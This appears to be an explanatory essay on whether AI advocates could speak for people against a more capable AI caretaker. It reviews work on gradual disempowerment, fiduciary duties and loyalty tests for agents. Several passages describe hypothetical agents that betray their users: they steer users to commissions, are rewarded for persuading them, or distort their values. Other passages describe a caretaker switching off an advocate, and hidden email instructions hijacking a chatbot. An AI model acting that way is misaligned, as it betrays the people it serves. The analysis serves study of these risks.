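# AI advocates for humans: can they be independent of the AI systems that care for people?

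## Why a person might need an AI to speak for them

An AI advocate is an AI system that represents one person, or a defined group of people, in dealings with companies, public offices and other AI systems. A modest version might argue with an insurer over a refused claim. The harder case, which nobody faces today, would be living under a caretaker, meaning an AI system or group of systems that is more capable than people, provides what they depend on and decides much of how they live.

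Ruth, a hypothetical retired bus driver, has her housing assigned by an AI caretaker. It calculates that she would live three years longer in a drier town 300 kilometres away, and it schedules the move. Ruth wants to stay. Her friends live in the building, and she has never managed to explain why that matters more to her than three years of life. A generation earlier she could have withheld her rent, gone on strike with the other drivers, helped vote out the council or taken her landlord to court. Those methods worked because somebody needed something from her or feared something she could do. The caretaker doesn't need her rent or her driving. Elections still take place, but the people she votes for ask the same caretaker what is feasible. Ruth can object, but the caretaker has far more information about her lungs than she does and reasons faster than she can read. An AI advocate would make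 her objection for her, with speed and knowledge closer to the caretaker's.

### How people could lose their leverage without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could end up in Ruth's position without any AI system rebelling. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. The paper attributes this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but mostly to these systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which means they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. This implicit pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

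In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, households lose that income, and production can shift towards what the remaining buyers want. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits with today's rentier states, which live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Automated police would also remove the safeguard of officers refusing orders. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear along with them, but this would not limit ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to one another.

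People could come to need an advocate even if no AI system seeks power. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that does not, and a ministry under pressure from rival states faces the same choice over whether to keep those checks. People also cannot count on one part of society to correct another. For example, if AI takes their jobs and the state supports them with payments, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

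Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-driven activity outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Ruth's case is relative because she is warm and well fed, though she is about to move against her will. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call such a loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way to regain it. This can happen even if people keep their formal authority. People can delegate a great deal to machines without permanently losing influence, so long as they can take the decisions back.

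*How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) disputes this argument on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but they doubt that it will keep its force once politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. The disagreement is therefore about who carries out the result of a vote, and whether voters could replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different premise, that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war or a political halt could interrupt it, so gradual disempowerment is a risk that depends on continued progress rather than a forecast.

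Some early evidence suggests that people willingly hand over their judgement to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved more often than usual of those with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Some people regretted sending messages the assistant had written, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study covers individual conversations, so it cannot show that institutions are ceasing to need people. It is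 directly relevant to advocates because a system that speaks for Ruth could replace her words and values with its own, and she might like it for doing so.

People already disagree publicly about whether to hand over decisions to AI deliberately. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly oppose this. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

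### What "cannot enforce anything" assumes

The claim that people can no longer enforce anything needs a precise meaning, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, supplies one. In Mohseni's model, people have two sources of leverage over an AI. It may need what they supply, or they may be able to hurt it if cooperation fails. Write θ for the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce with no human help, and γ for the damage people could do, as a fraction of that same output. Write x for the share of all resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them better off than that only if

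x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In the functional form that Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need one fifth of the total, so x is 0.2. If the AI can produce only 60 per cent of its output without people, and people could destroy another 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. This is above 0.2, so a tolerable deal is possible but not guaranteed. If the AI can produce 95 per cent without people, and people could destroy 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. This is below 0.2, so no tolerable deal is possible, even though people still contribute something.

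The damage term tends to shrink by itself as AI grows. Sabotage that destroys 10 units of output removes a tenth of the output of a system that produces 100 units, but only a thousandth if the system produces 10,000. "Cannot enforce anything" describes the limiting case, where θ is 1 and γ is 0. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that growing capability leads there. The AI's dependence on people may continue if new tasks that only humans can do keep appearing.

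The assumption concerns only what humans can do to the caretaker and leaves open what the caretaker values. An AI that gives weight to human welfare will set resources aside for people even if they can't threaten it, but it may still serve them badly. Mohseni shows that an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare is less aligned with their actual welfare than it appears. Ruth's caretaker, for example, may sincerely care about her but measure her welfare in years of life. An advocate could tell the caretaker what that measure leaves out.

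Other AI systems may also still have power. Laws could bind the caretaker after people have lost all leverage, but Mohseni points out that the enforcer would then have to be another AI or a constraint built into the caretaker. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to be bound by law in practice, to use contracts and courts for their own ends, and eventually to write, interpret and enforce law. A court that humans don't control might therefore rule for Ruth and have its ruling obeyed.

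Competition among AI systems helps less reliably. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence will take less if people can flee to its rivals. People who cannot flee might still protect themselves by threatening to produce only enough to subsist. Both arguments apply only to people whose work is valuable. Ruth produces nothing of use to a rival caretaker, so it would need some other reason to take her in.

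*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Ruth, for example, might have a settled right to refuse a move, which the caretaker respects even though she can't force it to. But any bargain struck without power has a limit. If the caretaker is wholly indifferent to Ruth and no other powerful system takes her side, even a perfect argument from her advocate will change nothing.

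### An agent to watch another agent

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that speak for people among their possible remedies, but such delegates bring an old difficulty of their own. Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. In Thompson's example, a lawyer (the principal) tells a mechanic (the agent) that her car is making an odd noise and asks for a repair. Delegating saves her from having to learn about engines, but without that knowledge she cannot easily judge the work. If the mechanic says the gearbox needs replacing for $1,800 when the real problem is a loose bracket that would cost $40 to tighten, she may well pay. She can rely on courts, reviews and other garages for protection. Thompson is interested in the case where the agent is so strong that no third party can enforce the contract, which is also Ruth's case.

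The lawyer might ask a friend who repairs cars to check the diagnosis. That helps less if the friend learned the trade from the same faulty manual as the mechanic or collects a share of the mechanic's bill. It may not help for long if the friend rents a workshop from the mechanic and can lose it next week. An AI advocate can fall short in each of these ways. Understanding how it might share the caretaker's "manual" requires knowing roughly how developers build such systems.

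Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and other material. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes the base model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues describe how developers often build a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward in fine-tuning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, and it can pass on the teacher's habits and errors as well as its skills. Two systems with different names and owners can therefore share a base model or a teacher. A system's training lineage is the whole chain of data, base models and teacher models it descends from.

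### Three kinds of independence

An advocate has *independent judgement* if it does not share the caretaker's mistakes and blind spots. It has *independent interests* if neither its own values nor any reward gives it a reason to side with the caretaker against the person it represents. It has *independent tenure* if the caretaker does not choose, supply, alter or remove it. People might mean all three when they ask for an "independent" advocate, but an advocate can have one without the others.

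Suppose a developer with no ties to the caretaker trains Ruth's advocate from scratch on different data. The advocate notices that the caretaker's forecast leaves out how losing her friends would affect Ruth's health. But its developer rewards it for each case it closes, and talking Ruth into moving is the quickest way to close hers. The advocate therefore has an interest in her moving, even though its judgement is independent of the caretaker's.

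Now suppose that the advocate has nothing to gain from the move but was built from the same base model as the caretaker. In the medical records used to train both systems, an old person's refusal to leave home often appears as a symptom of depression. The advocate interprets Ruth's refusal that way and agrees with the caretaker in good faith, which leaves her with no one on her side. Secure tenure would not have prevented this, because a human council could appoint the advocate, hold the only power to dismiss it, and still choose a distilled copy of the caretaker because it scored best on the tests.

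Loyalty and competence are separate from independence and from each other. A loyal advocate may have no aim except Ruth's good, yet be unable to follow a forecast that runs to thousands of pages, so it never finds the one assumption on which her move depends. An independent advocate may come from an unrelated lineage, have no stake in the outcome and be safe from the caretaker's reach. Its independence removes its reasons to betray Ruth but gives it no reason to try hard for her. If it cares no more about her than about the housing plan, it files her objection, records the refusal and moves on to the next case.

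A third advocate may be both loyal and very able. It finds the flaw in the forecast and wins for the first twenty residents who object, but the caretaker switches it off before Ruth's turn. The caretaker could do this without hostility if it mistook the advocate for a faulty program that keeps people from moves that would lengthen their lives.

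## What an AI advocate is: the proposals compared

An advocate is one kind of intermediary. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) places intermediaries on three scales. The first runs from representatives, who act for a single principal as a lawyer should, to go-betweens, who move back and forth between principals as a matchmaker does. The second measures whose interests the intermediary advances (its principal's, its own or a third party's) and how much value it takes out of the dealings it handles. The third measures how far the intermediary constitutes the relationship, meaning how far it determines what the two sides can do with each other. A telephone line determines almost nothing because it carries any conversation, while eBay determines a good deal more, since it blocks its users' attempts to swap contact details.

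On these scales, an AI advocate is a representative that advances the interests of the person it represents and leaves her dealings with others as open as it can. Since these are scales, a system can be more or less of an advocate. An advocate can't leave those dealings entirely open. Ruth's advocate has to choose which argument against her move to put first and how much of the caretaker's reply to pass on to her. If it is her only channel to the caretaker, it also decides in practice what she can ask for, even if it is loyal.

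### Advocates, ombudsmen, guardians and platform agents

Three other roles superficially resemble that of an AI advocate. An ombudsman investigates complaints impartially. A guardian makes decisions for a person. A platform agent is an assistant that a company such as Google or Meta controls and designs to serve its own business.

| Role | Acts for | Whose interests it advances | How far it shapes the relationship | What it does about Ruth's move |
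|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | One person or a defined group | That person's, as she sees them | Little, but never zero | Argues that she should stay, because she told it to |
| Ombudsman | Neither side in advance | Fair treatment of both sides | Little: it reports and recommends | Checks whether the caretaker followed its own rules, and may find against her |
| Guardian | One person | That person's, as the guardian sees them | A great deal: it decides in her place | Decides whether she goes |
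| Platform agent | Goes between the user and everyone else | The platform company's | A great deal: the company sets the options | Shows her the homes that earn its owner a commission |

The three scales do not quite separate an advocate from a guardian, since both act for one person and aim at her good. They differ in who makes the final decision. Suppose Ruth's advocate comes to believe that three more years of life are worth more than her friends downstairs. It should tell her so, then argue her case anyway if she hasn't changed her mind. A guardian with the same belief would sign the transfer papers. In practice, one role can gradually turn into the other. If Ruth tells her advocate to settle small matters without asking, and it settles a thousand a day, it will have decided a large part of her life by the end of the year.

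An ombudsman's findings can carry more weight than an advocate's arguments because an ombudsman is impartial. But an ombudsman helps Ruth only if her case was mishandled, and her caretaker may have followed all its rules. None of the six proposals describes an ombudsman. The closest is the clearinghouse proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an independent service that would monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion and give people some recourse after misconduct. Policing those transactions is a narrower job than hearing a complaint against the system that runs someone's life.

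Suppose a large technology company sells a personal agent that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. The agent could act as her representative when it writes to an airline about a refund, because it has one user and one opponent, and its owner usually has no reason to prefer the airline. The agent might not represent her as well when the owner has a stake, for example when one of the shops it could buy from pays the company a commission, or when she wants to cancel the service and move everything the agent has learned about her to a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to do badly in such cases. An agent can favour its owner's products or those of firms that share revenue with the owner, and the knowledge it has built up about the user over years makes it hard for her to leave. This is a prediction about platform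 agents in general, not a finding about any one product. In a dispute with the company itself, though, the agent lacks independent tenure however it behaves, because the company can alter it or switch it off.

### Proposals for markets and platforms

Kapoor and colleagues call their alternative an agent advocate. It would deal, on the user's behalf, with the companies that now stand between people and the rest of the internet. Users would control it and run it on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and it would have no competing duty to a platform. It could read a social media site and retrieve the posts without the tracking and advertisements, or merge several messaging services into one group chat. It could also do the tedious work of organising users who share a complaint.

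They argue that a platform gets much of its power from acting for both sides of a deal at once, so if buyer and seller each have their own representative, the platform is less able to rig the market between them. Some matchmaking service would still have to introduce the two, but an agent can watch it more closely than a person can and leave it more easily.

Kapoor and colleagues set three conditions for this. People need affordable computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, because a platform that releases a model can use its licence to forbid agents that draw revenue away from it. Agents need common standards, including shared protocols and credentials that show what an agent can do and which person or company is responsible for it. Competition authorities also have to stop platforms from shutting the agents out. Few users would build their own agents, so small companies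 would build most of them. Kapoor and colleagues admit that these companies would have the same profit motive as the platforms, and that ensuring an agent's loyalty to the person it acts for is far from solved.

Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, gives the advocate more opponents, including insurers, property developers, delivery firms and the neighbours. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. These transaction costs prevent most deals. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of the costs. Each person's advocate would learn their preferences through long conversation and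 then bargain all day with other people's agents.

In Krier's main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route down a street where a child has asthma. The family's advocate signals a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 29 households want 2 cents each and the child's family wants $3, a total of $3.58. If a detour would cost the truck $2.50, it takes the detour. If a detour would cost $5, it pays the $3.58 and uses the street, which leaves both the residents and the firm better off than a ban would. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, everyone's agents drop the price to zero.

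The sums depend on residents starting with a right to clean air. If trucks start with a right to use the street, the family has to pay them to stay away. It may not be able to afford $2.50 for every passing truck, even though it would have refused $2.50 to put up with the fumes, and then the child breathes them. Krier accepts that who holds the right at the start affects who ends up richer and sometimes what happens, and so treats it as a constitutional choice that should start from existing law and be changed through democratic politics.

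Advocates could also bargain in groups. Krier imagines a factory that proposes to raise its emissions and 10,000 residents who would each accept $200 to allow it. No resident would hire a lawyer over $200, but their agents could instantly form a coalition and ask for $2 million. The factory would pay if it stood to gain $3 million, but would drop the plan if it stood to gain only $1.5 million.

Holdouts are a problem for any such group. For a neighbourhood facing a developer, Krier suggests that each owner privately state the least she would accept, and argues that exaggerating gains her nothing because all owners receive the same price. But the owner whose figure sets the price can gain by exaggerating. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and all of them must agree, the common price has to be $30,000. The third owner can claim to need $40,000, and will collect it if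 the developer still goes ahead. The scheme therefore has to rely more on Krier's other remedy, a tax on whatever value an owner claims.

Krier's advocate obeys the law first, then the terms of the company that provides it, and serves its user within those limits. Krier thinks users will face almost no barriers to switching agents and will soon abandon one that exploits them, so competition should keep the company from doing so. Kapoor and colleagues instead predict that leaving a personal agent will be harder than leaving a website. Who is right depends largely on whether users can take the agent's knowledge of them to a new one. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to guarantee this portability, and Krier's argument about competition depends on it just as much.

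In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) rejects the middle layer of that arrangement. A guardian angel is a language model trained to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences (it is not a guardian in the table's sense). It should leave its principal free of pressure from anyone else's aims, including those in a provider's terms of service. It should also amplify her rather than replace her, and help her develop her own ideals instead of settling for average ones.

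Gwern would build one by training a model on a person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what she would say and choose. Training would continue during use, so corrections would change the model permanently, and the model would put a question to her when it was unsure. Gwern thinks a description of the user in an ordinary chatbot's prompt cannot replace this training, because the chatbot keeps the personality its maker gave it, loses most corrections when the session ends, and may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Gwern speculates that a model that takes itself to be Ruth would have no more reason than Ruth to send a stranger her passwords.

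Guardian angels would screen messages for scams and propaganda, do their principals' work and take part in politics on their behalf. Gwern wants a startup to build them on secure servers, at first for people such as chief executives and researchers. They would cost more than $1,000 a month, though Gwern expects costs to fall. Gwern calls a guardian angel trustworthy by definition because it shares its principal's values, but this holds only if the emulation succeeds. A model could predict Ruth's sentences very well without sharing any of her values. Gwern likewise says of chatbots that understanding what a user cares about is different from caring about it.

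### Proposals for the years before people lose their leverage

Kulveit and colleagues, whose account of gradual disempowerment opened the case for advocates, describe their own version in a single line. They want AI delegates that can advocate for people's interests with high fidelity while keeping up with the competition that is pushing people out. These delegates would face markets, states and culture together. Kulveit and colleagues don't specify who would build the delegates or what powers they would hold. They list the idea among other ways to strengthen human influence, such as faster democratic processes and better forecasting tools. They also warn that making institutions easier for people to influence may not be enough. A direct democracy, for instance, could leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual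 Disempowerement*, has since argued that personal representatives help only at the margin, partly because states and corporations pursue their own goals.

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, is much more hopeful. The "intelligence curse" is the worry that most people will lose power because nobody needs their labour. Greenblatt thinks the problem would be mostly resolved if every person had, early enough, an AI representative that was loyal to her and competitive with other people's systems. The representative would advise her and act for her at her direction. It would warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. It would also tell her when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, unless she asked it not to.

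Part of its job would be to copy, on a small scale, whatever works for more powerful actors. For example, if large funds grow by 30 per cent a year and Ruth's savings grow by 3 per cent, then after ten years her wealth relative to theirs is (1.03 ÷ 1.30)¹⁰, or about a tenth, of what it was. A representative that invested as well as the funds do would keep her share from shrinking. Investing well would do nothing for a person with no savings, and one respondent to Greenblatt asks what a representative could possibly do for such a person.

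In the same post, Greenblatt separately proposes that law or custom oblige AI companies to let outsiders fine-tune and realign their models. The access would extend to the model's internal weights, not just its prompt, and third parties would inspect it or hold copies of the weights themselves. Many firms could then compete to offer versions of the strongest models that are more loyal to users, much as several browsers run on Google's Chromium engine. Greenblatt considers this more achievable than forcing companies to open-source their models, because they would keep most of their profits and would not have to publish the models. It would still need a safeguard against misuse, such as building biological weapons. Greenblatt calls the two proposals "synergistic", so representatives would benefit from this obligation without strictly depending on it.

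Commenters disagreed about whether the duty would help. One argued that companies already train models to be helpful and that most people's useful personal data would fit into a prompt. Another, like Gwern, expected that aligning a model to an individual user would require fine-tuning. The first commenter is right if an agent fails Ruth only because it lacks information about what she wants, since a prompt can supply it. But if the maker has trained the agent not to press certain complaints, such as those against the maker, saying in the prompt that Ruth wants to press one may not change what the agent does.

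Greenblatt presents all this as quick guesses, written in about an hour and a half, and is unsure whether good representatives would arrive before people had lost much of their power. The timing matters because representatives are supposed to help people use the power they still have.

### Advocates among superintelligent systems

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) assumes that loss has already happened. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Every human being would have an Advocate, a very capable AI that would use her share of resources to create a world to her taste. These worlds would not overlap, though people could pool their resources and live together. Roko thinks most human conflict comes from proximity, so separating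 people would leave much less to police.

What remained would fall under baseline rules that ban unwanted torture and stop people from using their worlds as weapons. Roko suggests that the rules could be negotiated with AI assistance when ELYSIUM is set up, and that other AI systems would check for aggression. In the discussion of the proposal, Roko adds a way to settle narrow disputes. If Bob's Advocate spends 5 units of computing resources on something Ruth cannot bear, Ruth's Advocate can give up 5 of Ruth's units to stop it, and the system destroys both amounts. Both sides would lose resources, so they have a reason to negotiate first. Thomas Cederborg objects in the same discussion that people who wish others harm would have powerful Advocates too.

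ELYSIUM's Advocates are closer to guardians than the others are, judging by who has the final say. Greenblatt's representative acts at a person's direction. Krier's advocate and Gwern's guardian angel act on a learned model of her preferences, which she can correct. An ELYSIUM Advocate acts on what she would want if she knew more and thought better, so she may not recognise the result as her own wish.

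### What breaks under a caretaker

Kapoor et al., Krier and Gwern write for a world where people can buy things, sue, vote and switch suppliers. Krier expects the agents to become superintelligent, but his proposal keeps property, courts and a state. Kulveit et al. and Greenblatt write for a period when people are losing these powers but still have some of them. Only ELYSIUM assumes that superintelligent systems already arrange the world.

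In Ruth's building, the market proposals lack the conditions they depend on. Suppose her advocate says, as Krier's would, that she would accept the move for $60,000. If she has a right to stay, the caretaker must pay her or let her stay, but somebody has to enforce that right. Krier gives this task to courts and the state, and calls it non-negotiable. If the caretaker has the right to allocate homes, Ruth has to make the offer. Say she lives on an allowance of $2,000 a month and offers $300 of it to stay. The offer shows that she would rather give up her holidays than her neighbours, but it does not bind the caretaker, which pays her allowance. The caretaker could accept the $300 and move her anyway, or let her stay and return the $300 in next month's payment.

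Krier discusses a related problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can break promises because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with it. Krier replies that open records of agents' deals would make breaking a promise politically damaging, and that automated audits would help catch abuses. Both safeguards depend on someone being able to punish the ruler once the abuse is public. A caretaker that no human can punish would face no consequences, even if the record showed exactly what it took from Ruth.

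Coalitions weaken for the same reason. The factory had to negotiate with 10,000 residents because it needed their consent. A caretaker needs no one's consent, so 300 tenants who together refuse to move have no more leverage than Ruth has alone. Their objections might still persuade it that its forecast is wrong about others besides Ruth. Competition between providers does not restore the leverage either. If every advocate runs on computing power that the caretaker supplies, the caretaker can switch off Ruth's advocate whichever provider she uses. Krier's order of loyalties also becomes a liability, because an advocate that obeys the law before its user will obey whatever law the caretaker drafts.

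The conditions that Kapoor and colleagues set have a similar problem. They rely on governments to fund public models, on standards bodies to certify agents and on regulators to make platforms admit those agents. These institutions can put pressure on Meta, but they could get Ruth's advocate access to the caretaker only if the caretaker chose to cooperate.

Gwern's method loses less, because learning what a person values does not require enforcement. A model that had questioned Ruth for years might explain why the people downstairs matter more to her than three years of life. But it may not be able to check the caretaker's work. Gwern says that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment and probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent AIs.

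Greenblatt's representative would have been most useful to Ruth decades earlier, when she drove a bus and could still strike. It might have pressed for a binding right to refuse a move, and for a way to uphold that right without depending on her. ELYSIUM also relies on an early settlement, because someone has to set its baseline rules at the start for AI systems to enforce.

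## Loyalty: whose interests the advocate serves

All these proposals require a loyal advocate, but they differ on what it should be loyal to. It could follow Ruth's instructions, a learned model of her preferences, or a prediction of what she would want after more thought. A version of this problem arises in the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees, doctors and lawyers who must put someone else's interests before their own. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two justifications for this obligation. The client depends on knowledge and power that the fiduciary has and she lacks. She also cannot write a contract that covers every decision the fiduciary will face, so the law supplies a general standard to fill the gaps. Both reasons apply to Ruth, who needs an advocate because she can't check the caretaker's forecast herself.

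### What a fiduciary owes

The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to benefit itself or a third party at the client's expense. Ruth's advocate would breach it by dropping her objection to suit the company that runs it. The duty of care requires competence and preparation. Even an advocate with no conflict of interest would breach it by telling Ruth the forecast was sound after processing only the summary. The duty of confidentiality covers what Ruth tells the advocate. Suppose she admits that she would move if her closest friend came too. If the advocate repeats this to the caretaker, it reveals the least she would accept. The duty of obedience requires the advocate to follow her instructions and stay within the authority she has given it.

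Lawyers disagree about how much of loyalty is obedience. On one reading, a loyal fiduciary does what the client says, and on the other it uses its own discretion to serve her best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests reading for AI, because people can't give complete instructions to a system they don't understand, and the system's design can influence which instructions they give. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

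An advocate that always followed the best-interests reading would become Ruth's guardian. The email example suggests a more modest use for that reading. If Ruth quarrels with a neighbour and tells her advocate to accept the move, it could tell her that it will wait a week before giving up the flat, because she can't get the flat back once the caretaker has reassigned it. She keeps the final say and gains time to change her mind. But if she still wants something a year later that the advocate calculates is bad for her, delay doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the advocate has to argue for what she wants or stop being an advocate.

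### From legal duties to a design

Benthall and Shekman turn these duties into a six-step procedure for designing or auditing an AI system. The designer first defines the context in which the system will act, because nobody is a fiduciary in every part of life. Ruth's advocate might act for her in housing disputes but have no authority over her savings. Next, the designer identifies the principals and ranks them if there are several classes. A medical AI could owe loyalty to patients but only obedience to the staff who operate it. Ruth's daughter would like her mother to live nearer, but her good intentions don't make her one of the advocate's principals.

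The third step, assessing the principal's interests, is much harder. A system can learn from what people do, what they say or how well they are. Many goals can explain the same behaviour, so thirty years in one building could reflect friendship, habit or a dread of moving. People also often seek help when they are failing to act in their own interests. Their stated preferences depend on how the question is worded. Ruth might answer differently if the advocate offers her three more years of life than if it asks her to give up her friends. Surveys of well-being avoid some of these problems but may miss what matters in a housing dispute.

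The designer must also choose β, the weight of each year relative to the year before. Suppose Ruth would live 12 more years at home, each worth 10 units to her, or 15 years in the drier town, each worth 8.5. If β is 1, moving has the higher total, 127.5 to 120. If β is 0.9, the total for staying is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹²) ÷ 0.1, or about 72, and the total for moving is 8.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁵) ÷ 0.1, or about 68. Staying now has the higher total, although nothing about Ruth's life has changed. For people who save too little, Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might learn a person's rewards at one level of patience and then advise her as if she were more patient. In Ruth's case, her advocate would then agree with the caretaker.

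Sometimes the law defines a client's interests, so the designer doesn't have to. Under the prudent investor rule, a trustee manages money according to modern portfolio theory and need not sell shares that a beneficiary objects to on political grounds. Under a "prudent resident" rule that measured interests in years of life, the decision would go against Ruth whatever she said.

If the advocate has several principals, the fourth step is to combine their interests. Voting theory offers no method without drawbacks. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any ranked vote with one winner either lets one voter dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Fiduciary law requires only impartiality, which is easier to achieve and allows unequal treatment as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism determines it. An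 advocate for forty tenants could therefore concede Ruth's move to save ten others and still be impartial, which gives Ruth a good reason to want her own advocate.

The designer turns to loyalty and care only after that. For loyalty, Benthall and Shekman combine a general rule, that the system must not conflict with the interests it has assessed, with specific rules on matters such as disclosure and data collection. Care covers harmful errors, including those that appear when a system works in conditions unlike its training. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company, Zmeta, that treats time spent on its service as evidence of users' interests. A court could find this negligent, given what researchers know about addiction. Ruth's caretaker makes a similar mistake by treating years of life as a measure of her interests.

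Benthall and Shekman don't think following the procedure would guarantee compliance with the law. The procedure also makes the whole design depend on the assessment step. If that assessment is wrong about Ruth's interests, an advocate that loyally acts on it will do her more harm the more capable it is.

### Who answers for a breach

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, would place a duty of loyalty on both the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which offers the agent to users. The duty would not fall on the AI agent itself, because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and keep it from steering users towards their own products against the users' interests.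 They could use the data it gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. Some high-stakes actions would need the user's explicit approval.

Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, puts responsibility on the deployer and focuses more on how the duty arises. An AI system can create the duty by how it presents itself and the trust it cultivates. If a company's chatbot assures Ruth that it is on her side, and she relies on it, the company could owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality in whatever the chatbot undertook to do for her. Marks would not let the company use standard terms of service to escape these duties.

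The two disagree about whether this needs a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect courts to do little until Congress acts, because the law of agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users don't control AI agents in that way. Marks thinks courts can begin now, because they have long used trust and reliance to recognise fiduciary relationships in unfamiliar settings. This would be quicker, but Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that under any approach based on private lawsuits, few users will sue, because they can't see an agent steering them and each usually loses little. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report harmful incidents to a regulator.

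Both accounts are much weaker if no court can compel anyone. A judgment against the company that built Ruth's advocate is useless if the company can ignore it or if the caretaker now runs the company. Courts run by AI might enforce the duty, as Kolt's account of law under superintelligence allows, but they would first have to accept it as law. The four obligations would still be useful as a specification that a developer could build into the advocate beforehand. Disclosure might also help Ruth a little, since she could discount advice from a source with a conflict of interest. But as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to turn to.

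### Testing an agent against its contract

Few companies offer this kind of loyalty today. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepts a fiduciary's duties. Greenwood proposes instead writing specific duties into a contract and testing whether an agent fulfils them.

The test has 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses. Greenwood ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt gave the agent duties to act on authorised requests, be loyal, take care, obey the user's limits and disclose conflicts. It also specified those limits, such as $200 per purchase and a list of approved sellers. The agent had to ask for confirmation before buying anything, because a uniform law in the United States lets people cancel some automated transactions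 that gave them no chance to correct an error. Seven rule-based scorers checked for particular behaviours, and a larger model, GPT-4o, compared each response with a description of what a loyal agent would do.

The agent passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. The GPT-4o judge passed it in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5 per cent) and all 7 business ones. The agent also passed every check for conflicts of interest, the part of the test closest to loyalty in the strict sense, but only three scenarios contained a conflict that the scorer could assess. An agent that gave in to a commission one time in five would still pass three such checks about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. An earlier version of the scorer recorded a pass whenever it found no conflict to check, but Greenwood corrected it to mark those scenarios "not applicable".

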